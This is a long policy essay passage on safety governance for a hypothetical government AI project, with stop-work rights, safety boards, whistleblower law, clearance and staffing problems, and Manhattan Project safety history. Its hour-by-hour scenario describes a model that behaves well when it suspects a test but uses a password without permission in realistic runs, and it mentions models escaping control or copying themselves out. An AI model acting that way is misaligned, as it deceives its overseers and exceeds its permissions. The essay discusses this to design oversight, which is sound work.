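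Her main precedent is stop-work authority, a common safety rule in construction and manufacturing that lets workers refuse hazardous work without punishment. Toyota goes further and lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops the line. American law supports a narrower right. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but the ruling doesn't let them shut down the plant.

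The comparison with Toyota also somewhat understates how hard it would be for an engineer to halt the project. A car worker can usually point to the fault, and short stops are routine. An engineer who halts the country's most important research project over an odd pattern in test results will feel much more exposed.

A spy could also use a halt to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. She also considers allowing staff only to request a pause, with the compliance or risk team required to review the request quickly. That would make sabotage harder, but it would be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes or hours, which she calls speculative but does not rule out.

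### Safety cases and the board

Other halts would be scheduled. The project would need its board's permission before a model's initial training, before the later training that shapes its behavior, before staff used it internally, and before it got access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If the evidence was unclear, the project would wait.

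Civilians would lead the board, and its members would need specific knowledge of catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. She wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding and limit them to technical safety. The board could keep a model switched off, but it would not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards. She admits the boundary is blurred, because fear of falling behind can affect how much risk board members will tolerate.

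A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, but would not choose which models to train or which safety research to pursue. The reasoning comes from a 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals. Measuring a risk is a factual task, but managing it means deciding how much risk to accept, and people who do both may let the decision distort the measurement. The council did not recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separation and suggests weekly joint meetings to improve communication. Independence would protect the team's estimates from pressure, but it would not make them accurate, since nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes.

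She believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her safety-case rule would probably have to pause. She accepts this, though she cannot say how long the pause would last.

### One engineer's report, hour by hour

Suppose an engineer tests a partly trained model on two sets of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look. On the artificial-looking tasks, the model never uses a password without permission, and its written reasoning mentions that someone may be checking. On the realistic ones, it uses a password without permission in six of 50 runs.

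At 10:15 she asks the point of contact to stop the training run, and he does so without judging whether she is right. By 11 she has sent a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. They consider the innocent explanation that the realistic tasks might have implied the model had permission, so they reword the tasks. The model still uses the password in four of 50 runs.

At 2 p.m. the teams decide that the concern is credible and report it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch. If the model had been copying itself out of the data center, an emergency alert could have reached them and the president that morning. The training team offers to train the behavior away by evening, but the risk monitors object that the model might only learn to recognize tests better. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behavior.

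The board meets at 6 p.m. Suppose it has five members and four must vote yes to resume the training run. Three want to continue with closer monitoring, and two want to know the cause first, so the run stays stopped until the training team can present a better safety case.

The supermajority rule determines the outcome in this case, but the report might never have reached the board. If the compliance team had dismissed six runs in 50 as noise, training would have resumed by lunchtime, and the engineer's only recourse would have been the dissent channel. The NRC aims to settle a dissent within 135 business days, or about six months, though it can move faster in urgent cases. In six months, an AI project might finish the model and use it to build the next one, so it would have to answer dissents within days.

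The project would also need to define what justifies halting training. Models may often recognize tests, so a project that halted whenever a model appeared to recognize one might rarely be able to train. The engineer has a better reason to call for a halt, because the model behaved worse when the test was less obvious.

### Whistleblowing about classified work

If the project ignored her, the engineer might look for help outside it. Federal whistleblower law can protect employees who go to Congress or the press, but POGO notes that this holds only when no law restricts the material. The protection therefore wouldn't cover giving classified evidence to the press. A federal employee could still take the evidence to an agency's inspector general, to people in Congress entitled to receive it, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' retaliation claims.

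Her rights would also depend on which agency ran the project. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide for public employees, treats contractors, intelligence staff and the military separately. The Whistleblower Protection Act, the main law for civilian employees, excludes the intelligence agencies, so staff of a project inside the National Security Agency would rely on other rules. Those rules may offer little in practice. Investigators examined 190 alleged reprisals at six agencies and found that only one had ended in the whistleblower's favor, after 742 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, an article reposted on Seenthis. The intelligence inspector general's office halted the inquiry after learning that one of the inspectors was suing the CIA as a whistleblower, so the figures need some caution.

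Lab employees working under contract would depend on a provision of the defense authorization act for 2013. Congress made the provision permanent in 2016. It protects employees who report to members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract, company managers responsible for investigating misconduct, and certain others, but not those who report to journalists or outside safety researchers. It does not cover work for intelligence agencies.

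A contractor's employee may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. This wording suits a cracked pipe in a reactor, because an inspector can say which pipe might fail and what would leak. The engineer in the example can say only that a model behaves worse when it does not identify a situation as a possible test. She does not know what harm it might do, or when, and competent colleagues could disagree about whether there is any danger. The NRC explains that a disclosure can be protected even if it turns out to be wrong, provided the employee reasonably believed it. That helps someone who was wrong about a specific danger more than someone with a well-founded but vague fear. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

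Even using an official dissent channel might not be protected activity. The Office of Special Counsel told POGO that the question was "untested".

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but a state law probably could not govern a federal project. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties but was still in committee in June 2026. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, it would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Supporters are mainly worried about companies. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, criticizes AI firms for using severance and nondisclosure agreements to discourage reports to the government. It is less clear how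 much the bill would help government employees.

The threat of prison for disclosing classified work also counts against the idea that ownership hardly matters.

### Rules that leaders can rewrite

Leaders who write a project's safety rules can also ignore or rewrite them, and a race gives them a reason to, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its pledge to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project could keep to its pause thresholds more easily than competing companies can, but it would still be racing China. Its leaders would be especially likely to ignore or rewrite the safety-case rule, because that rule would probably stop the project just as they thought they were about to win.

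Even an established safety agency like the NRC can come under this kind of pressure. Under an executive order, it is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Its dissent process is under pressure too. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wants the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". That is a fair request when a case can take most of a year, but a leader who disliked dissent could use the same argument to reduce the process to a formality.

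Hastings-Woodhouse's answer is to put the most important rules into law. If Congress gave the board its veto, a director who trained a model without the board's permission would be breaking a statute rather than an office policy. Congress could also write dissent channels into the whistleblower acts. It has intervened in an agency's internal culture before, when it required the NRC to report how the agency had responded to its own study of reprisals. Outside enforcement is also possible. For example, the NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a formal letter about a "Chilled Work Environment", in which workers are afraid to raise concerns.

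Formal channels also leave records that Congress can ask for. Murray and Kaptur demanded every dissent that NRC staff had filed about the current revisions, and management's replies. But they are the senior minority members of their subcommittees, so they cannot by themselves force the agency to hand over the documents.

A law also depends on officials willing to enforce it, and presidents can remove many of them. Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025) reported that by that June the White House had also removed the leaders of the Office of Special Counsel and of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. In *No Independence?*, Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel until 2025, argues for abolishing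 it.

An AI safety board would be vulnerable in the same way, since a president who could dismiss its members could do so the first time they voted to stop. Congress could make this harder by denying money to any large training run the board had not approved. The president could still nominate more compliant members, but the Senate would have to confirm them, which would take time and alert people outside the project that something had gone wrong.

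## Would safety researchers move into a classified project and stay?

An AI safety board with a legal veto would need researchers who could tell it when to use it, and many of those people now work for private labs. A classified project could lose researchers who are ineligible because of their nationality, give up waiting for a clearance, refuse the pay, or object to the work. Labs don't publish direct figures on these losses, so most of the available numbers are proxies.

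### Citizenship

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization instead, but it goes no higher than Secret, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the agency that runs most background investigations. The authorization covers a single project and ends when the project does. The rule comes from *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which requires "compelling reasons" and leaves the decision to each agency. If a project classified its most worrying test results as Top Secret, none of its foreign researchers could see them.

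Nobody has published the share of safety researchers who are foreign citizens, but the share in AI generally is probably large. Temporary visa holders earned 58 percent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Among authors at American institutions, about 35 percent had a first degree from China, and a similar share had one from the United States.

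Education is only a rough guide to citizenship, because someone who studied in Beijing may since have become an American citizen. Conference authors also include many academics. The Economist found a lower figure at OpenAI, where 15 percent of 483 people credited on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though that list included marketing and design staff. These figures are consistent with 30 to 60 percent of a safety team being non-citizens, but that range is a guess.

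Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance either. Investigators consider foreign relatives and financial ties, so an American researcher with parents in Shanghai might wait a long time and then be refused.

### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's foreign staff

A safety researcher can lose access to models because of nationality, even at a private lab doing unclassified work. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "all foreign persons" inside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the controls covered the company's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms that Anthropic stopped those employees from using the models. They regained access when the government lifted the controls on June 30.

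The order exempted green-card holders, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, which corrected a rumor that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had been locked out. A clearance rule would be stricter, since green-card holders are not citizens.

Just Security adds that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. But a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum offered to help labs vet their staff, which could make it easier to keep foreign researchers.

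Rules that restrict what foreigners can see are more likely to affect safety staff than most of their colleagues. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon may produce information that export law forbids a foreigner to see. According to Just Security, labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some of these tests, even if they can otherwise use the models.

A project could reduce the problem by clearing only the people who need it. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of AI security levels, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that most lab work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Strict isolation would affect only small groups. But some safety researchers would probably be in those groups, because interpretability work means examining a model's internal calculations.

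### Refugees in the Manhattan Project

The American government has relaxed its suspicion of foreigners before. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and until that October the law had treated him as an enemy alien. Hans Bethe, a German refugee who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had become an American citizen only in 1941. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, let the physicist Joseph Rotblat join the British team at Los Alamos while he was still a Polish citizen.

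The project also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But a citizenship rule would have kept out Fermi too, and it would not have stopped Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviets, because he was born in New York.

The present rule rests on an executive order, so a president could rewrite it. The political obstacle is larger than it was in 1942, because the refugees had fled the governments they were working against, while many Chinese researchers have families in China and can go back. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. A safety researcher rejected by an American project might end up at a Chinese lab.

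### The wait for a clearance

An initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs. That is 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A researcher who applied on the day of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic could expect an answer around February 10, 2027, two days before the Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its work.

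Other official figures look better, mostly because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but it counts only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. It also estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. Starting work does not itself give someone access to classified results, so a safety researcher could spend months on the payroll without access to the model that most needs checking.

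The wait for a security clearance alone probably wouldn't drive away many people who wanted the job. It would do more harm by leaving the safety team short-staffed while the new project was choosing its rules. The government could shorten the wait for a few hundred important people, as long as their cases were simple.

Some researchers may dislike the vetting more than the delay. Under Executive Order 12968, cleared employees must agree to let investigators obtain their financial, credit and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, such as a suspected leak. This consent lasts until three years after their access ends.

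### Pay and equity

Most federal employees could not earn more than $195,200 in 2025, and the limit for senior executives was $250,600. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration and wants it to hire more AI experts.

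Bonuses help only a little, because they normally cannot raise a federal employee's total pay above $250,600. The Office of Personnel Management can allow more for "critical" positions, and the Pentagon has a separate authority to pay a limited number of highly qualified experts outside the usual scales. Mahmood wants Congress to create a similar authority for AI, capped at 20 experts per agency. Twenty positions would be enough to staff a good testing office but not to take in a large lab's safety team.

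Equity could matter more than salary. A new federal employee may have to sell shares in companies affected by their work, and would give up any unvested shares. At a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, those shares could be worth many years of federal pay.

Much of this problem would disappear if a contractor ran the project, as at Los Alamos, because the government could then agree to match the researchers' salaries. If state control of the company stopped its shares from rising, compensating researchers for that would be harder.

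Some people will accept less money to work in government. The US Tech Force, a government program for technologists on one- or two-year terms, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But expressing interest takes little effort, and few of those people can have been experienced alignment researchers.

### Petitions and resignations in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted protests by employees at other labs. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10 the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of rival labs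 also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Separately, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to chief scientist Jeff Dean asking for the same two limits, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Google signed its classified agreement anyway. In May, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that about 1,000 people had signed another letter opposing military uses of the company's AI.

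Far fewer people are known to have left. Fortune's March article named one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and was not a safety researcher. Others may have left quietly. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google let that contract lapse, but staff now have less influence. One person told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder.

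These counts are a poor measure of how many safety researchers would refuse classified work. Most signatories probably don't work on safety, and those who signed the joint letter objected to two particular uses, not to working for the government. Many lab employees want more government involvement, including the 1,200 who asked in July for help building tools for a slowdown. There seems to be no published survey of whether safety staff at the leading labs would apply for a clearance. Their willingness would probably depend on the project's purpose, since testing models for deception is easier to accept than building weapons.

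### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he asked to go home. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He refuted much of their evidence, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

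In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the other Manhattan Project scientists stayed. The most common reason, he wrote, was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. So a state project can keep nearly all its scientists after their original reason for joining has gone. That is good for retention but less reassuring about risk culture. Secrecy also prevented Rotblat, the only one who left, from influencing anyone who remained.

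Many more left after the war. The staff of Los Alamos fell from more than 3,000 to roughly 1,000, and Fermi, Bethe and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, all returned to universities. Many of the others were young soldiers who wanted to go home, so not everyone who left was rejecting government work. Still, the laboratory had relied on a wartime emergency to keep people in an isolated town under Army rules. An AI project might have to last for years in peacetime while private companies tried to hire its staff. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

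### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing of almost four weeks. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against him. The majority was troubled by his past associations with Communists and by his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed in 1949. The commission upheld the result four to one, citing his character and associations rather than his views on the bomb. Many physicists did not believe these were the real reasons, and hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed protests.

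Prominent scientists kept advising the government after Oppenheimer's security hearing, though some people had predicted that scientists would stop. Isidor Rabi, who had testified for Oppenheimer, continued to chair the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, and Hans Bethe, another defense witness, later joined the president's. The hearing may have made scientists less frank more than it made them less willing to advise, but nobody can count the objections that cleared scientists kept to themselves.

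An AI researcher who opposed a training run could reasonably worry about losing their clearance, as Oppenheimer lost his. The Energy Department vacated the decision against him in 2022, 55 years after his death. Losing a clearance would mean losing the job, and since 1988 American courts have generally refused to review an agency's judgment about who should have one.

### Safety researchers who already work for governments

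Governments have recruited respected safety researchers. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, hired Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom leads the UK institute's work on model transparency, according to *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* by MATS, a research training program that Bloom attended. Bloom's team studies how to catch models that deliberately underperform on tests, which is close to the work a classified project would need.

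These examples show that some leading researchers will take government jobs, probably for less money. They are weaker evidence about classified jobs. Both institutes publish research, and their staff can talk to colleagues elsewhere and build a reputation. Staff on a classified project would lose much of that.

Keeping experts may also be harder than hiring them. The American institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut a third of the staff at the main civilian cybersecurity agency and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The center often criticizes the administration, but a researcher with a secure job at a lab would notice cuts on that scale whatever their politics.

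### How many of 100 would remain?

Suppose a government takes over a lab with 100 safety researchers and requires all of them to get Top Secret clearances. The percentages in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the losses combine, and each applies to the people left after the previous step.

| Obstacle | Optimistic assumption | People left | Pessimistic assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
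| Citizenship | 70% are citizens | 70 | 40% are citizens | 40 |
| Clearance | 95% wait and pass | 67 | 75% wait and pass | 30 |
| Pay | 95% accept | 63 | 50% accept | 15 |
| Consent | 90% agree to the work | 57 | 60% agree to the work | 9 |

The optimistic case assumes that a contractor runs the project and roughly matches lab pay. The pessimistic case assumes that researchers earn federal salaries and have to sell their shares, and that the project also builds weapons. Even in the optimistic case, the project loses 43 people, 30 of them because of citizenship.

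The government could change much of this. In the pessimistic case, matching lab pay so that 95 percent accepted would raise the number who stay from 9 to 17. Alternatively, the project could require clearances for only half the jobs and give the other half to foreign citizens first. With every other assumption unchanged, 24 people would stay in the pessimistic case and 83 in the optimistic one.

The calculation wrongly treats the obstacles as independent. A researcher who strongly believes in the project may accept both low pay and a long wait. The calculation also ignores new recruits and counts everyone equally, although a team might recover more easily from losing ten junior members than from losing the two who designed its tests. Even a few refusals to consent could be especially harmful, because the people who refused might be the ones most likely to challenge a bad decision.

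### Evidence that would narrow the range

An anonymous survey of safety staff at the main labs could replace most of these guesses. Respondents would need to report their citizenship and any close foreign relatives, then say whether they would accept specific jobs, such as a post requiring Top Secret clearance at current pay with no right to publish. Their answers would be more useful than answers to a general question about working for the government.

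Anthropic could also say how many of its safety researchers lost access to Mythos and Fable in June, what work stopped, and whether any of them left afterwards. OpenAI has promised to keep cleared staff involved in its Pentagon work, so it could report how many safety researchers it asked to apply for clearances, how many agreed, and how many were still in those roles a year later. Those numbers would reflect actual choices, although researchers might be more willing to volunteer for a few classified posts at a private company than to stay in a lab that had become entirely secret.

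## What Manhattan Project secrecy did to safety knowledge

Safety researchers who stay on a classified project may still be unable to learn what they need from colleagues, or to warn people in danger. Both problems arose in the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. General Groves compartmentalized the work, but scientists had started the secrecy themselves. *Restricted Data* (2021), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how the refugee physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission before the Army was involved.

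### Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium used in a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and most workers knew neither. One chemist there had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

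A Los Alamos scientist discovered a serious danger at Oak Ridge by chance, probably in 1944. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its enriched uranium, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos. In the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked if they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and when they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

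The Army had considered this danger. Officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and they expected never to have that much in the plant. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb could therefore start a chain reaction. Feynman wrote that the plant would have blown up, though he also mentions the more likely result, a burst of radiation that would have killed the people nearby.

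Physicists had studied slow neutrons openly in the 1930s, so the missing fact was not much of a secret. But the people who understood it did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium.

Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate how much uranium could safely collect in one place. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the storage was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The staff could fix the problem simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes farther apart.

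The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and designed a new plant so that a single stuck valve would not cause a dangerous build-up.

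Feynman was probably right that workers need to understand the reasons for safety rules. A worker told only to keep boxes of uranium a certain distance apart has no reason to think about what is stored in the next room, or what would happen if a water pipe burst.

The colonel had a reasonable worry, though. The amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction was one of the bomb's central secrets, and anyone who learned the safety limits learned something about that amount. Safety staff could also be spies. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge during the war as a radiation safety officer, which gave him access to much of the site.

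Feynman told this story years later, partly to entertain, and he is its hero. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers work out safe storage procedures. Hugh Paxton's early history of the field, which Schlesser (1992) included in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, gives another reason for the ignorance, which is that nobody yet had enough enriched uranium or plutonium for the experiments that could have guided the plants' designers. More openness would have given Oak Ridge the principle sooner, but not exact limits.

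### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos differently. He held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could hear about work across the laboratory, and Groves reluctantly accepted it. Junior people could speak up at general meetings, where Feynman kept complaining that the laboratory stored bomb secrets in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks. When the physicist Edward Teller said he kept his most important papers in a desk drawer, Feynman slipped out and emptied the drawer.

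Even inside Los Alamos, some people did not know what their work was for. The Army had sent young soldiers to run the machines that calculated the energy of the bomb's explosion, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine in three months and invented a way to correct errors without starting again.

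The explanation was only part of the reason for the improvement. Feynman had also replaced a distracted supervisor, and the group learned to run several problems at once. But someone who knows what a number means is more likely to notice when it is wrong, which is useful in safety work too.

### The deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Both victims of the two fatal accidents at Los Alamos understood the danger very well, so ignorance does not explain the accidents. They were working with plutonium cores close to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The experimenters surrounded a core with material that reflected neutrons back into it and watched their instruments to see how close it was to criticality.

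On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a core by hand, with only a security guard nearby. He dropped a brick, the core went critical, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone but still allowed them to assemble cores by hand.

Nine months later, on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing a colleague how to do a similar experiment with beryllium shells. The upper shell slipped, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin immediately knocked the shell away, stopping the reaction, but he died nine days later. Seven other people received radiation doses.

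*Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report by Raemer Schreiber, who was working in the same room. Slotin had said he could do the demonstration "in about two minutes", and Schreiber had joked that in that case he would leave. Schreiber did not blame Slotin and thought everyone present who understood the experiment was equally responsible, because none of them had objected.

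Schreiber also doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, since Slotin had nominally followed the existing ones. He wanted several people to see each plan in advance, with any one of them able to veto it, and an observer at every new experiment to stop anything hazardous. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. Decades later, Vaughan named a similar problem the normalization of deviance.

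Malenfant, writing 50 years later, was harder on the laboratory's managers and called them negligent. Two experiments in July 1945 had already produced larger bursts of radiation than anyone intended, but the experimenters were behind a concrete wall and received low doses. The managers therefore knew both the danger and one way to reduce it. The wartime urgency to which Paxton attributes the work by hand is a weak excuse, because Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender and Slotin's happened in peacetime.

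The laboratory stopped assembling cores by hand after Slotin's accident and moved the experiments to a site where people could run them from a distance.

It is hard to show that secrecy contributed to either death. An outside inspector might have asked why anyone needed to hold the shell by hand, but many open laboratories in the 1940s had no such inspector either. The later history is better evidence that sharing helps. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American criticality accident to 1978 and the last reported one anywhere to 1999. It credits the decline partly to specialists sharing lessons, along with better standards, design and oversight. American and Russian specialists also wrote a joint history of their countries' accidents, which would have been hard to imagine in 1946.

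### A new safety profession

The Manhattan Project also did some safety work well. Scientists at the project's University of Chicago laboratory were worried about their own exposure to radiation. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the laboratory, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Compton gave the division two equally important aims, protecting the project's workers and the public.

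Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, led a group within the division. Its members were the first people to call themselves health physicists and to work full time on radiation protection, according to ORAU's *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project (ca.1943)*. The name was partly a disguise because it did not reveal that the group worked on radiation, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*. *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) traces the field's professional society back to this wartime work. The society has its own journal, and an offshoot of it became a separate professional board.

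So a secret project can create a safety profession that outlasts it. It helped that Compton set up the division early and that many of the scientists faced the danger themselves. An AI project could easily set up a safety division early. Reproducing the personal danger would be harder, because a badly behaved model would not usually harm its developers first.

The health physicists' need for data also led to one of the project's worst abuses. Doctors knew that radium had poisoned the women who painted watch dials with it, but nobody knew how much plutonium a person could safely absorb. In the spring of 1945, urine samples suggested that some Los Alamos workers were close to the plutonium limits, which were based on animal studies. Over the next few years, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how their bodies handled it. Most of the patients apparently did not know they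 were part of an experiment, according to Mark Goodman, who later worked for the committee that investigated it. The committee found no evidence that the plutonium had made any of the patients ill.

### The 1947 memorandum on human experiments

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947. A senior Manhattan Project doctor had just recommended declassifying a paper on the plutonium injections because he saw nothing in it that the secrecy rules protected. In February a declassification officer refused. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995), the officer feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring.

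On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this into a general policy. He wrote that the commission should not release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that officials should classify such papers as secret. He made an exception for medical treatment and noted that the commission's general manager had prohibited further experiments of this kind. The blogger Valtin (2012) reproduces the whole memorandum in *U.S. AEC document*.

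The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that declassification staff at first applied Haywood's instruction to routine health checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures to plutonium. Another colonel told them that only deliberate experiments had to be secret. But that September the commission's acting medical adviser proposed restricting all documents that gave information about "known medical or public health hazards", which other plants would have needed to protect their workers.

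The commission's insurance officials also began to review medical papers before release. In 1948, officials argued against publishing one radiation study because unions could use it to demand hazard pay. They also feared it would help injured workers' lawyers, according to Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994).

In 1947 the commission required doctors to get patients' informed consent, but it hardly circulated the requirement among its own researchers. AIP reported in *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) that many of the government's consent guidelines never reached the experimenters who needed them.

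A presidential order in 1951 limited classification to matters of national security. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials then used informal methods, such as telling researchers to keep some unclassified information from the press. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections.

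Today's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment may offer little protection on an AI project. The project's worst test results would be embarrassing, but they would usually also have some real connection to national security, so an official could cite security while classifying them to avoid embarrassment.

### The 1949 iodine release at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the bombs. Between 1944 and 1947 its plants released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) During the war Du Pont, the chemical company that ran the site, proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's security. In 1946, a Hanford biologist used a false name and pretended to work for the Department of Agriculture so that he could measure radiation in the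 thyroids of animals on nearby farms without alarming their owners.

After the war, safety improved a great deal without much openness. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers decided that wartime risks were no longer acceptable, and by 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

That December the site deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in one day so the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the radioactive gases they gave off. In this experiment, known as the Green Run, operators processed uranium fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers that normally removed most of the iodine switched off. The weather was worse than planned, and the gases stayed near the site for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered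 acceptable for permanent contamination, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

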